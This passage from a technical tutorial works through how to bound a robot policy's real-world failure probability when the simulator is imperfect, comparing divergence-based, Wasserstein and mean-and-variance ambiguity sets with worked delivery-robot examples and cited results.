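| KL | 0.154 | 10% |
| Chi-squared | 0.44 | 7.6% |
| Bounded ratio | 3 | 3% |

Each radius limits only the size of the shift, so each set also contains a shift of the same size that falls entirely on the conditions in which the robot fails. In the KL set, the adversary can make those conditions ten times as common. The bounded-ratio set comes closest to the true 2.6% because it limits every condition separately. When a tester knows which variable shifts and has counted failures for each of its values, the direct calculation is better than any of the five sets because it allows only that shift.

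The bounded ratio has the opposite weakness, since it can exclude small changes in continuous noise. Suppose the simulator draws a normally distributed sensor error, and the real error has a standard deviation 10% larger. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.0097, almost exactly the radius used for the robot. But the ratio of their probabilities grows without limit as the error grows, so no value of *B* covers this change. A tester who prefers the ratio set has to cut off the noise at some maximum size or switch to a more forgiving measure.

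KL divergences add up over independent draws, so a radius that is sensible for one noise source may be far too small for a whole rollout. If the robot's sensor draws a fresh error at each of 100 steps and every draw has the 10% larger spread, the divergence between the two distributions of rollouts is 0.97. A KL set that size allows a failure probability of 40%. The extra noise may hardly affect the robot, because the errors partly cancel and the controller corrects the rest. The divergence can be much smaller when measured on the outcome or on a score, which is a reason to measure the shift there whenever real data permit it.

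### Rare failures

How much model error a policy can tolerate depends on how that error is measured, even if the policy fails only once in a million simulated rollouts. Certifying that failure rate at 95% confidence would take about three million rollouts without a failure. The next table applies the earlier radii to this policy and to one that fails a hundred times less often, treating both failure rates as already certified.

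| Set | Worst case per million if 1 in a million fails | Worst case per million if 1 in 100 million fails |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.02 | 20,001 | 20,000 |
| Reversed KL 0.01 | 9,960 | 9,950 |
| Hellinger 0.05 | 5,140 | 5,010 |
| KL 0.01 | 1,570 | 955 |
| Chi-squared 0.02 | 142 | 14 |
| Bounded ratio 2 | 2 | 0.02 |

Under a KL radius of 0.01, the failure probability can rise from one in a million to about 1.6 in a thousand. Reducing the failure probability in simulation a hundredfold lowers this worst case by only 40%. Birrell and colleagues say this happens because KL controls the average logarithm of the probability ratio. A rare event contributes little to that average, even when its probability rises a thousandfold.

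Rényi divergences of higher order penalise large probability ratios more. For a limit on the divergence of order α > 1, the bound of Birrell and colleagues makes the worst case at most a constant times *p* to the power (α − 1)/α. At order 2, which corresponds to chi-squared, the exponent is 1/2, so making a policy a hundred times safer lowers the bound by a factor of ten. The bounded ratio is the limit of the family as α goes to infinity. Its exponent is 1, so the worst case falls in proportion to *p*. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL and the exponent approaches 0. Chi-squared, the higher orders and the bounded ratio therefore remain useful for rare failures. Under the other limits, making a policy safer eventually barely lowers the certified worst case, which for total variation can never fall below the radius.

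Bounding the ratio requires the most knowledge, however. Birrell and colleagues fitted a model to the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries. In this model, the probability of a very early failure falls off as a power of time, but the data contain hardly any early failures to check that power. If the real probability falls off more slowly, the ratio between reality and model has no upper limit, so a bounded-ratio set excludes the possibility an engineer would worry about most. Birrell and colleagues propose instead that the tester state how often ratios of each size occur, and they derive a set that limits Rényi divergences of many orders at once. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) also notes that the choice of ambiguity set may strongly influence the worst-case tail.

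KL can still improve on a set with no limit on ratios. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) studies a planning problem in which an extreme event has a probability of 1% in the data. A set based on Wasserstein distance raised this probability to 8.5% in the worst case. Adding a KL term to the distance reduced it to 4.79%, since KL penalizes multiplying the probability of one unlikely scenario.

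### Delivery times and other scores

Many requirements concern a cost instead of a pass or fail, such as how long a delivery takes. Vincent and colleagues measure the shift in such a cost by a one-sided version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

max over x of [ F_sim(x) − F_real(x) ] ≤ α

Here F(x) is the share of rollouts with a cost of at most *x*. For delivery times, the limit means that for any deadline *x*, the share of late deliveries is at most α higher in reality than in simulation. The distance is one-sided, so deliveries that arrive sooner in reality don't increase it. Total variation limits the difference in probability of every event, including a missed deadline, so any upper limit on it is also a valid value of α.

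With a pass/fail cost, the limit α is the outcome gap. Vincent and colleagues' robust bound on the failure probability is the exact binomial bound plus α, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.02, the delivery robot passes the 5% test if it fails in at most 20 of its 1,000 simulated rollouts. If the tester trusts the simulator, the robot can fail in up to 38 and still pass.

Vincent and colleagues extend the method to two measures from finance. One is the value-at-risk at level τ, the cost that a rollout stays at or below with probability τ. For τ = 0.95, it is the delivery time that 95% of runs meet. If there is no gap between simulation and reality, their bound is one of the simulated costs, picked by a binomial calculation. With 1,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, it is the 39th-longest simulated delivery time. To allow for a gap of up to α, they apply the same rule at level τ + α. If the gap is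 at most 0.02, at least 95% of real runs meet a time that 97% of simulated runs meet, so the bound becomes the 21st-longest time. Without this adjustment, a gap of 0.02 could reduce the confidence of the 39th-longest time from 95% to about 6%.

The conditional value-at-risk is the average cost over the worst 1 − τ share of rollouts, for instance the slowest 5%. Any bound on it from a finite sample requires a prior limit on very high costs, because a rare, extremely long run could otherwise raise the average without appearing in the sample. Vincent and colleagues assume a known maximum cost, such as a time limit after which the operator stops the run. They treat a small share of probability, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), as if it had the maximum cost. For 1,000 rollouts at 95% confidence, this share is 3.9 percentage points. The robust version adds α to this share.

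For the slowest 5% of deliveries, the ordinary bound places 3.9 of those 5 percentage points at the time limit. With α = 0.02 the share rises to 5.9 points, which is more than the whole tail, so the bound equals the time limit. For the slowest 20%, those 5.9 points are less than a third of the tail, so the bound is still somewhat informative. A tester who wants to allow for model error and average over a thin tail needs many more rollouts, and more rollouts don't help if α alone exceeds the tail.

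Vincent and colleagues tested these formulas in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, by changing the spread of the random starting position. For the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they computed value-at-risk bounds from one noise level and checked them against others. At each level they drew 1,000 bounds and estimated the true value from 10,000 rollouts. The bounds held at least as often as the theory guaranteed. When the real noise was smaller than the simulated noise, the guarantee was pessimistic. The shift had made the bound safer, but the distance was still positive because it measures the largest gap across all cost values, including those irrelevant to the bound. Vincent and colleagues note that a tester who knew exactly which simulated percentile matched the real one could avoid this pessimism.

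For the Ant, the four-legged walker, they built robust failure bounds with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The bounds held with at least their stated confidence whenever the real failure probability exceeded the simulated one by at most α. Both tests changed a single noise setting inside the same simulator, so they confirm the formulas but don't show what radius α a physical robot would need. Their correction for picking the best of several policies works the same way for robust and ordinary bounds.

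Weber and colleagues' Hellinger certificate also handles scores that lie between 0 and a known maximum. It uses only the mean and variance of the score in the nominal environment, and for a given mean, a policy with more consistent results loses less in the worst case. Suppose an operator stops every delivery after 10 minutes, and simulated deliveries take 3 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 1 minute. With a Hellinger radius of 0.05, the worst-case average is about 3.2 minutes. If each delivery instead either finished immediately or was stopped at 10 minutes, with the same 3-minute average, the worst case would be nearly 3.7 minutes.

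Their certificate treats the system as a black box, so it needs neither gradients nor smoothness. They contrast it with earlier certificates based on Wasserstein distance, which require smooth models and had been applied only to small image datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They applied theirs to large image classifiers on ImageNet and to language models. For a real sample, however, they estimate the mean with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the delivery robot already failed the ordinary test. A pass/fail requirement makes Hoeffding's inequality unnecessary, because the variance of the outcome is always p(1 − p) and the exact binomial bound on p can go straight into the formula.

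### Regions that contain the whole trajectory

Some testers want to know where the system may go as well as how often it fails. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) computes a flowpipe, a region around the predicted path that contains the system's entire real trajectory with a chosen probability. If a flowpipe with 95% probability touches no obstacle, the collision probability is at most 5%.

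They first simulate tens of thousands of trajectories and train a neural network to predict a trajectory from its starting state. A verification tool then computes the region containing every path the network can predict from the permitted starting states. Because the network makes errors, they simulate new trajectories and record the largest prediction error in each, after scaling the errors so that positions, angles and speeds are comparable. They then widen the region by an amount based on a high percentile of these errors. Using the largest error avoids a separate guarantee for each of the 1,200 numbers in a quadcopter's trajectory, 12 for each of 100 time steps. For a probability of 99.99%, they used 20,000 new trajectories, while their earlier method would have needed at least 24 million.

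The method accounts for model error in its last step. Hashemi and colleagues assume that the distribution of real trajectories lies within a given f-divergence of the simulated one. By the data-processing inequality, the same limit applies to the distributions of prediction errors. The two-outcome calculation then gives the percentile to use in simulation so that the target still holds in reality. For total variation, this percentile is the target plus the radius, so a 77% guarantee with a radius of 0.225 requires a region that covers 99.5% of simulated trajectories. If the tolerated failure probability is no larger than the radius, no region can meet the target.

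To test the method, they built "real" systems by increasing the noise in a simulated quadcopter and in a time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, a small unstable system. They estimated the shift in the prediction errors from 300,000 trajectories and confirmed it was below the assumed radius. The table shows how often the real errors stayed within the computed limit, with and without the allowance.

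| System | Assumed radius | Estimated shift | Guaranteed | Achieved with allowance | Achieved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 0.25 | 0.24 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol | 0.225 | 0.21 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the allowance, the limit missed its target in all three cases. The quadcopter's flowpipes still contained all 10,000 test trajectories without it, because the earlier steps had already made the region larger than necessary. For the van der Pol oscillator, 95.9% of trajectories stayed inside the flowpipe computed with the allowance, but only 56.5% stayed inside the one computed without it.

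The achieved figures also show how pessimistic a total variation set can be even when its radius is nearly exact. In the van der Pol test, the calculation allowed coverage to fall by 22.5 points, from 99.5% to 77%, but it actually fell by less than 4. The worst member of the set moves all the probability it can to where the prediction fails. Extra noise spreads the same amount of change over the whole range of errors, and most of it stays within the limit.

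## Computing the worst case over a Wasserstein ball

Turning a passing rollout into a failure adds more to the Wasserstein distance the further its conditions have to change before the robot fails. Unlike the KL and chi-squared divergences, this distance stays finite when a model includes conditions that the simulator never draws.

Suppose the simulator draws floor friction from the values 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and so on, and every real floor is 0.01 slicker. The two sets of values do not overlap, so the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, and the total variation distance is 1, the same as between the warehouse and an ice rink. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives an example of the same problem from insurance. An insurer's reserves jump with every claim, but analysts often model them as a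 continuous random path because it is easier to calculate with. The models with and without jumps can give nearly the same results, yet no KL ball of finite radius around one contains the other.

Even when a divergence is finite, it can rank an implausible shift as smaller than a plausible one. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compare the grey levels of a low-contrast photograph with those of the true scene and of an image almost too dark to read. The KL divergence from the photograph is 5.05 for the true scene and 2.33 for the dark image, so any KL ball large enough to include the true scene also includes the dark image. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, the order a viewer would expect. A divergence compares the share of pixels at each grey level separately and ignores how close two levels are.

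### Distance between environments, in units the tester chooses

The tester first needs a distance d(x, y) between any two individual environments. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions P and Q is then

W(P, Q) = min over pairings of E[ d(x, y) ]

A pairing specifies how much probability moves from each environment *x* to each environment *y* to turn P into Q. The distance is the smallest average length of these moves over all pairings. "Order 1" means that the average uses the lengths themselves, not their squares. A warehouse where every floor is 0.002 slicker than in the simulator is at distance 0.002, and so is one where 4% of the floors are 0.05 slicker and the rest match.

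An environment usually has several parameters in different units, and the tester has to decide how to combine differences in them into one distance. For the delivery robot, let the distance be the difference in friction plus one twentieth of the difference in parcel weight in kilograms, so that 1 kg counts as much as 0.05 of friction. Suppose the robot slips whenever friction is below 0.20 plus 0.01 for every kilogram it carries. With a 5 kg parcel, it slips below 0.25, so on a floor of friction 0.30 it has 0.05 to spare. The adversary can bring it to the point of slipping by reducing the friction by 0.05, which is a distance of 0.05, or by adding 5 kg, which is a distance of 0.25. The nearest failure is therefore 0.05 away.

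If the tester had entered the weight in tonnes without rescaling, the extra 5 kg would count as a distance of 0.005, and the nearest failure would be ten times closer, even though the robot and the warehouse are the same. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the scales are known. A sensible scale divides each parameter by the size of error that the tester considers plausible for it. Gao and Kleywegt note that the distance doesn't have to be symmetric. If floors wear smooth with use, the tester can assign a smaller distance to a loss of grip than to an equal gain.

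*Comparing structured ambiguity sets for stochastic optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) avoids a single exchange rate by giving each group of independent parameters its own transport budget. For the robot, the budgets might be 0.001 of friction and 0.1 kg of weight. In one of the paper's examples, several drones try to reach a target, and the distribution of the uncertain quantities is known only from 18 samples. The paper computes the lowest probability over each set that at least one drone arrives, and repeats the calculation 30 times with new samples. The result usually exceeded the required minimum with separate budgets but rarely did with a single ball. Both sets had to cover the error of a very small sample, so the gain may be smaller for a set that only has to cover a gap between simulator and reality.

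### Which rollouts the adversary moves

Let D be the distance from an environment to the nearest one in which the policy fails, with D = 0 if the policy already fails. Suppose that 10 of the delivery robot's 1,000 rollouts failed, 50 passed with D = 0.05, and the other 940 passed with D of at least 0.1. To turn one of the 50 into a failure, the adversary moves a probability of 0.001 over a distance of 0.05, which uses 0.00005 of the radius. A radius of 0.002 allows 40 such moves. With the 10 original failures, the worst-case failure rate over the ball around the sample is 50 in 1,000, or 5.0%. The adversary moves none of the other 940 because each would use at least twice as much of the radius.

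Gao and Kleywegt confirm that a greedy procedure of this kind solves the problem for a finite sample, and that the adversary never needs to split more than one rollout. Blanchet and Murthy describe the solution for any nominal distribution. The adversary moves environments closer to failure than some cut-off distance to their nearest failure, and leaves those farther away where they are. If some probability lies exactly at the cut-off, the adversary moves only part of it, as with the 40 out of 50 here. When failure means that one quantity exceeds a limit, such as a parcel weighing more than 30 kg, the worst case is usually the simulator's probability of exceeding a slightly lower limit.

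The example favors the robot because no passing rollout is very close to failure. Suppose instead that the passing environments lie at every distance from failure, with 1% of the probability in each interval of 0.01. Moving the nearest ones to failure then uses almost none of the radius *r*, and the adversary can move all those within a distance of √(2r). At a radius of 0.002 this distance is 0.063, so the adversary adds 6.3 percentage points and the worst case is 7.3%. Because of the square root, cutting the radius to a quarter only halves the added failures.

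In the original example, if every floor were 0.002 slicker, the robot would still fail in only 10 of the 1,000 rollouts. The same ball also contains the worst case of 5.0%, in which a few floors get much slicker and the others don't change. A tester who considers such concentrated changes implausible can use the order-2 distance, which averages the squared lengths and then takes the square root. Gao and Kleywegt prove their results for any order from 1 upwards. A uniform shift of 0.002 is still within an order-2 radius of 0.002, but the adversary can now move only (0.002/0.05)², or 0.16%, of the probability by 0.05, so the worst case falls to about 1.2%. The warehouse with 4% of floors 0.05 slicker is outside this ball because its order-2 distance is 0.01.

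### The bound and its proof

A direct search for the worst distribution has infinitely many unknowns, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. A dual bound replaces all of them with one number. For any λ of at least 0 and a ball of radius *r*,

worst-case failure probability ≤ λ · r + average of max(0, 1 − λ · D)

The average runs over the nominal distribution. One can read λ as a price per unit of distance. If a failure is worth 1 to the adversary, moving an environment to its nearest failure earns 1 − λD, and the adversary makes only the moves that earn something. The proof takes three lines, with [y fails] standing for 1 if the policy fails in environment *y* and 0 if it passes:

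1. For any two environments, [y fails] ≤ λ · d(x, y) + max(0, 1 − λ · D(x)).
2. Averaged over the cheapest pairing of the nominal distribution with a distribution P, this gives P(failure) ≤ λ · W + average of max(0, 1 − λ · D).
3. If P is in the ball, W is at most *r*, and the bound follows.

Only the first line needs checking. If the policy passes in *y*, the left side is 0 and the right side is never negative. If it fails in *y*, then *y* is at least D(x) away from *x*, so the right side is at least λD + 1 − λD, which is 1. The argument requires nothing of the policy or the simulator except that the outcome be a function of the environment. If a rollout also contains noise that the adversary is not allowed to change, the tester can measure D with that noise held fixed, and the same three lines apply.

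The inequality holds for every λ, so the tester can search for the λ that gives the smallest bound. The next table shows this search for the robot's sample at a radius of 0.002, assuming the 940 remaining rollouts are at least 0.1 from failure.

| λ | λ × radius | Average of max(0, 1 − λD) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4% | 1% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 8% | 1% | 9.0% |

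The smallest bound, at λ = 20, equals the 5.0% from the greedy calculation. Blanchet and Murthy prove that, for any nominal distribution, the smallest bound over λ is the exact worst case, provided that the set of failing environments includes its own boundary. The best λ is one divided by the cut-off distance, here 1/0.05 = 20. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the equality for balls around a sample when flat faces bound the safe region, as in the slipping rule above. In that case, if the distance adds up the parameter differences, the calculation is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and whose size doesn't depend on the radius.

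### From the sample to the simulator

The 5.0% is the worst case around a sample of 1,000 rollouts, so a certificate still needs an allowance for sampling error. The dual bound makes this simple because sampling affects only the average, and the radius enters only through the term λ · r, which involves no data.

The tester uses a first batch of rollouts to choose λ = 20 and then draws 1,000 fresh ones. With λ fixed, a rollout contributes nothing to the average if its D is 0.05 or more, and at most 1 otherwise. The average is therefore no larger than the probability that a rollout fails or comes closer than 0.05 to failing. The exact binomial bound applies because this is a yes/no event. If the fresh batch has the same counts as the first, the event occurred 10 times in 1,000, and its probability is at most 1.7% with 95% confidence. At a radius of 0.002, the certified worst case is 4% + 1.7%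 = 5.7%, so the robot fails the 5% test. At a radius of 0.0015, it is 3% + 1.7% = 4.7%, so the robot passes, as it would at any radius up to about 0.00165.

If the tester chose λ after seeing the fresh rollouts, the 95% confidence would no longer hold, for the same reason that it fails when an engineer certifies ten policies and keeps the best. The tester can instead validly fix a short list of values beforehand and raise the confidence of each bound. Even when λ is chosen in advance, it is best to pick a value that leaves few rollouts in the first batch just inside the cut-off, because the yes/no count treats them as complete failures. When λ is 20, for example, a rollout with D = 0.049 adds only 0.02 to the average but a full failure to the count.

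This calculation doesn't depend on how many parameters the environment has, because each rollout contributes one yes-or-no result. If the ball were centered on the sample, the number of parameters would matter a great deal, because with many parameters the radius needed to cover sampling error shrinks very slowly as data is added. The tester avoids that problem here because the policy is fixed and the ball is centered on the simulator's distribution.

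A realistic radius can still grow with the number of parameters, because shifts add up over a rollout, as KL divergences do. If each of 100 sensor errors is 0.002 too high, the total distance is 0.2. At λ = 20, the term λ · r is then 4, which makes the bound useless.

A policy that never fails in simulation can still have a worst-case failure rate above zero. If every simulated environment is at least a distance D from the nearest one where the policy fails, then with a ball of radius r the adversary can make the policy fail in at most a share r/D of environments. With r = 0.0015 and D = 0.5, that is 0.3%. To lower this bound for a given radius, engineers have to increase D by giving the policy more room for error in every environment.

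### Finding the distance to failure in a black-box simulator

The calculation so far assumes that D is known. A formula gives D in the slipping example, but most simulators only return the result of a rollout, and D depends on environments that nobody has run. Underestimating D can only increase the term max(0, 1 − λD), so the certificate remains valid, though it may be looser. Overestimating D may make the certificate too low. A valid calculation therefore needs a lower bound on D for every rollout.

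One can derive such a bound from the rollout's margin, which measures how far the policy exceeded the requirement (positive) or fell short of it (negative). For the robot, the margin could be its smallest clearance from any obstacle, in metres. Suppose the margin provably changes by at most *L*, a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of distance between two environments. The margin is zero or less in a failing environment, so an environment with margin *g* is at least *g*/*L* away from failure.

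If L is 4 metres per unit, a change in friction of 0.05 alters the clearance by at most 20 cm. A rollout that kept 20 cm clear therefore has a D of at least 0.05. The tester doesn't even need to compute D. Choosing a margin threshold *m* and setting λ = L/m turns the bound into

worst-case failure probability ≤ L · r / m + P(margin < m)

With L = 4, *r* = 0.0015 and *m* = 20 cm, the first term is the 3% from before. The second term is the probability that the simulated robot comes within 20 cm of an obstacle, which the tester estimates by counting the rollouts where this happens, as with ordinary failures.

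The constant L and the radius appear only as a product, so a proof that gives L = 8 instead of 4 has the same effect as doubling the radius, and the first term rises to 6%. Such proofs often give large constants for long rollouts. Suppose that a unit change in the parameters displaces the robot by at most *b* metres at each step, and that existing displacement grows by at most a fixed factor per step. After 100 steps, the total displacement is at most 100*b* if the factor is 1, but about 2,600*b* if it is 1.05. If the controller corrects a tenth of the deviation at every step, the factor is 0.9 and the total never exceeds 10*b*. A policy that actively corrects its errors is therefore much easier to certify, as long as someone can prove that it does so under all the conditions in question.

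Searching around each passing rollout for the closest failure gives only an upper bound on D, but the certificate needs a lower bound. If the search finds a failure at distance 0.05, the nearest one could still be at 0.02, in a part of the parameter space that the search missed. If that happened for all 50 of the robot's close rollouts, the worst case around the sample at a radius of 0.0015 could be as high as 6.5%, whereas the tester would have calculated 4.0%. Similarly, estimating L from pairs of simulated rollouts gives only a lower bound on L, because the true constant may be larger than the steepest slope among them, and the certificate needs an upper bound.

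Even an incomplete search can be enough to reject a policy. If the failures it finds are close enough for the adversary to reach a failure rate of 6% within the radius, the worst case around that sample is at least 6%. A tester can run a search before anyone tries to prove a Lipschitz constant, because if the result is far above the limit, a tighter proof won't make the policy pass.

### Contact and other jumps

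A Lipschitz constant exists only if the margin changes gradually, and contact often makes it jump. At one friction value the robot's wheel climbs over a door sill, and at a slightly lower value it slips back and the robot swings into the frame. The clearance drops from 20 cm to zero, and no finite L bounds that change. A policy that switches between separate actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, can cause a similar jump without contact.

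Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the extreme case, in which the nominal distribution always draws the value 0, and the loss is 0 at that value and 1 at any larger one. The expected loss is 0 under the nominal distribution, but the worst case is 1 at every positive radius. In the dual bound, D is zero because failures lie arbitrarily close, so a passing environment counts as a failure. This is correct, since a tiny shift would make the policy fail. Dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant taken from the smooth parts of the simulation would miss this failure.

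Softer contact models, which treat surfaces as stiff springs, replace the jump with a steep slope, so L exists but may be very large. If 20 cm of clearance disappears over a friction change of 0.0002, L is at least 1,000, and a rollout with a 20 cm margin is certified safe only for friction changes of no more than 0.0002.

The tester can treat the affected rollouts separately. Where the tester can prove that no jump occurs within a certain distance of a rollout, D is at least the smaller of that distance and g/L. Rollouts without such a proof get D = 0 and count as failures. Suppose 10 of the robot's passing rollouts involve the door sill. The failure count rises from 10 to 20, and the binomial bound from 1.7% to 2.9%. At λ = 20 and a radius of 0.0015, the worst case is 5.9% and the robot no longer passes. If 30 passing rollouts involved the sill, the count would be 40, and the robot would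 fail even at radius zero, where the limit is 38. Removing the sill or rerouting the robot may be easier than improving the mathematics.

### Average costs

For a cost that changes gradually, such as delivery time, the bound is simpler:

worst-case average cost ≤ average cost in the simulator + L · r

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the cost. The result follows from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use throughout. By this theorem, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their averages of any function with a slope of at most 1. If each friction change of 0.05 delays a delivery by at most one minute, L is 20 minutes per unit of friction, and a radius of 0.002 adds at most 2.4 seconds to the average delivery time. The tester still has to add an allowance for estimating the simulator's average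 from a finite sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also show that the bound is exact for a ball centered on a sample if the cost is convex and the parameters can take any value.

The pass/fail bound is a special case of the cost bound. The failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no Lipschitz constant, but max(0, 1 − λD) has a slope of at most λ and is never below the indicator. Applying the cost bound to this function gives the dual bound again.

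Blanchet and Murthy state the general rule that the worst case is infinite whenever the cost grows faster than the transport distance. The order-1 ball therefore gives an infinite worst case for the energy of a collision, which grows with the square of the speed. If the tester measures distance in units of speed, the adversary can take a small share *r*/*v* of the probability and raise the speed of those rollouts by *v*. This uses the whole radius *r* but adds energy in proportion to *r* · *v*, which grows without limit as *v* increases. To avoid this, the tester can restrict the set to speeds that the motors can physically reach, or use the order-2 distance, which is based on the square of the change.

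## Computing the worst case when only means and variances are trusted

Divergence sets and transport sets are both centred on a complete nominal distribution, and sometimes the tester cannot justify choosing one. A data sheet may give the mean and standard deviation of a braking distance without the underlying measurements. A position filter typically outputs an estimate and its covariance but no information about rare large errors. In such cases, the tester can use a moment-based set, which contains every distribution with the given mean and variance.

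The mean and variance have to be correct for the real environment. If the tester has raw results from real runs, counting failures is usually better, since 59 independent runs without a failure are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 5%. A moment-based set is more useful when only summary figures are available, or when someone has derived the mean and variance from component tolerances.

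### Cantelli's inequality for a margin

Let G be the margin of a rollout, with mean *m* above zero and standard deviation *s*, and let the rollout fail if G ≤ 0. For any number *c* of at least 0, consider the quantity

((m + c − G) / (m + c))²

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the rollout fails, so its average is at least the failure probability. That average depends only on the mean and variance of G:

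P(G ≤ 0) ≤ (s² + c²) / (m + c)²

The right side is smallest at c = s²/m, which gives the inequality that Cantelli published in 1928:

worst-case failure probability = s² / (s² + m²)

The bound is exact because one distribution in the set attains it. That distribution gives probability s²/(s² + m²) to a margin of 0 and the rest to a margin of m + s²/m. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a similar proof and shows that no other distribution attains the bound.

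Suppose the delivery robot's smallest clearance from any obstacle averages 60 cm, with a standard deviation of 12 cm. The worst-case probability of touching an obstacle is 144/3,744, or 3.8%, so the robot passes the 5% test. In the worst-case distribution, the robot clears everything by 62.4 cm in 96.2% of runs and touches an obstacle in the others. To pass, a policy needs a mean clearance of at least √19, or 4.36, standard deviations. With a mean of 60 cm, the robot would still pass if the standard deviation rose to 13.7 cm.

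Spread above the mean also raises the worst case given by Cantelli's inequality. If a robot clears every obstacle by 40 cm in half its runs and by 200 cm in the other half, the mean is 120 cm and the standard deviation is 80 cm. The worst-case failure probability is then 31%, although no run came close to failing. The tester can cap the margin at 40 cm without changing which runs fail. Every run then has the same margin, so the standard deviation and the worst case both drop to zero. But the tester now has to vouch for the mean and variance of the capped margin in the real environment.

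### What an assumption about shape is worth

Few real margins take only two values, so the tester may be willing to assume that the distribution has a single peak. The one-sided Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality then multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9, provided the mean is at least 1.29 standard deviations above zero. This lowers the robot's worst case from 3.8% to 1.7%. Ion and colleagues also describe the distribution that attains this bound, which puts most of the probability just above the mean and spreads the rest evenly over a long tail, a third of which lies below zero.

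The tester can also set an upper limit on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for most heavy-tailed ones. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, derive the exact worst case when the tester knows only the mean, the variance and this limit. The next table shows how many standard deviations above zero the mean margin must be under each assumption.

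| Assumption about the margin, besides its mean and variance | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.645 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Kurtosis of at most 3 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 6.76 |
| Single peak | 2.81 | 6.59 | 21.1 |
| Symmetric around the mean | 3.16 | 7.07 | 22.4 |
| None | 4.36 | 9.95 | 31.6 |

The single-peak assumption helps a lot at a 5% limit, but it lowers the bound only by a constant factor, so a 0.1% limit remains impractical. Under a kurtosis limit, the worst case falls with the fourth power of the ratio m/s instead of the square. Li and colleagues also show that a kurtosis limit doesn't help when the kurtosis of Cantelli's own two-point distribution is within it. At a ratio of 4.36 that kurtosis is about 18, so a tester with a 5% limit gains nothing from knowing that the kurtosis is below 20.

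The single-peak assumption is also doubtful when the margin jumps. If the robot's clearance was zero in all 10 failed simulation runs and clustered around 60 cm in the other 990, the distribution has two peaks, and the factor 4/9 can't be used.

### Several uncertain parameters

When failure depends on several parameters, the tester needs their means and their covariance matrix, which records how strongly they vary together. If the failing environments form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case as the Marshall-Olkin bound:

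worst-case failure probability = 1 / (1 + d²)

Here *d* is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the nearest failure, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation. Changing a parameter's unit doesn't change *d*, so the tester doesn't have to choose scales for the parameters, as a Wasserstein ball requires.

The robot slips when friction is below 0.20 plus 0.01 per kilogram of parcel, so its failure region is convex. Suppose friction averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and weight averages 5 kg with a standard deviation of 2 kg. If the two are uncorrelated, the worst-case probability of slipping is 4.8% and the robot passes. If heavy parcels tend to coincide with slippery floors, with a correlation of −0.5, it is 6.5% and the robot fails. The result depends on the correlation, which a data sheet that lists each parameter separately doesn't include.

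Often the safe region is convex and failure is everything outside it. A robot driving down a corridor might average 60 cm from each wall, with a standard deviation of 12 cm in its sideways position. By Chebyshev's two-sided inequality, the worst-case probability of hitting either wall is 12²/60², or 4%, so the robot passes. Adding Cantelli's bound of 3.8% for each wall gives 7.7%, which overstates the worst case because no single distribution with this variance can reach both bounds at once.

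For more complicated regions, a computer carries out the same argument as in the proof of Cantelli's inequality. It searches for a quadratic function of the parameters that is never negative and is at least 1 in every failing environment. The means and covariances determine the function's average, so the smallest average the search finds bounds the worst-case probability of failure. Both conditions on the function can be written as requirements that certain matrices have no negative eigenvalues. This makes the problem a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle well at moderate sizes. If the safe region has flat faces, the program has one matrix requirement for each face and one more to keep the function from being negative.

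Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, write out the program for failures outside an ellipsoid centred on the mean. If the ellipsoid's boundary is at Mahalanobis distance λ, the worst-case failure probability is the number of parameters divided by λ², capped at 1. A 5% limit then requires a distance of 6.3 with two parameters and 14.1 with ten. A normal distribution would need only 2.4 and 4.3, so the extra distance required when the distribution's shape is unknown grows with the number of parameters.

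*Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) notes that a single semidefinite program gives the exact worst case whenever quadratic inequalities define the failure region. The computation becomes hard once the tester adds limits on parameter values, such as requiring friction to be nonnegative. Leaving those limits out is always safe, but the worst case may then include impossible environments.

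### Ranges instead of exact values

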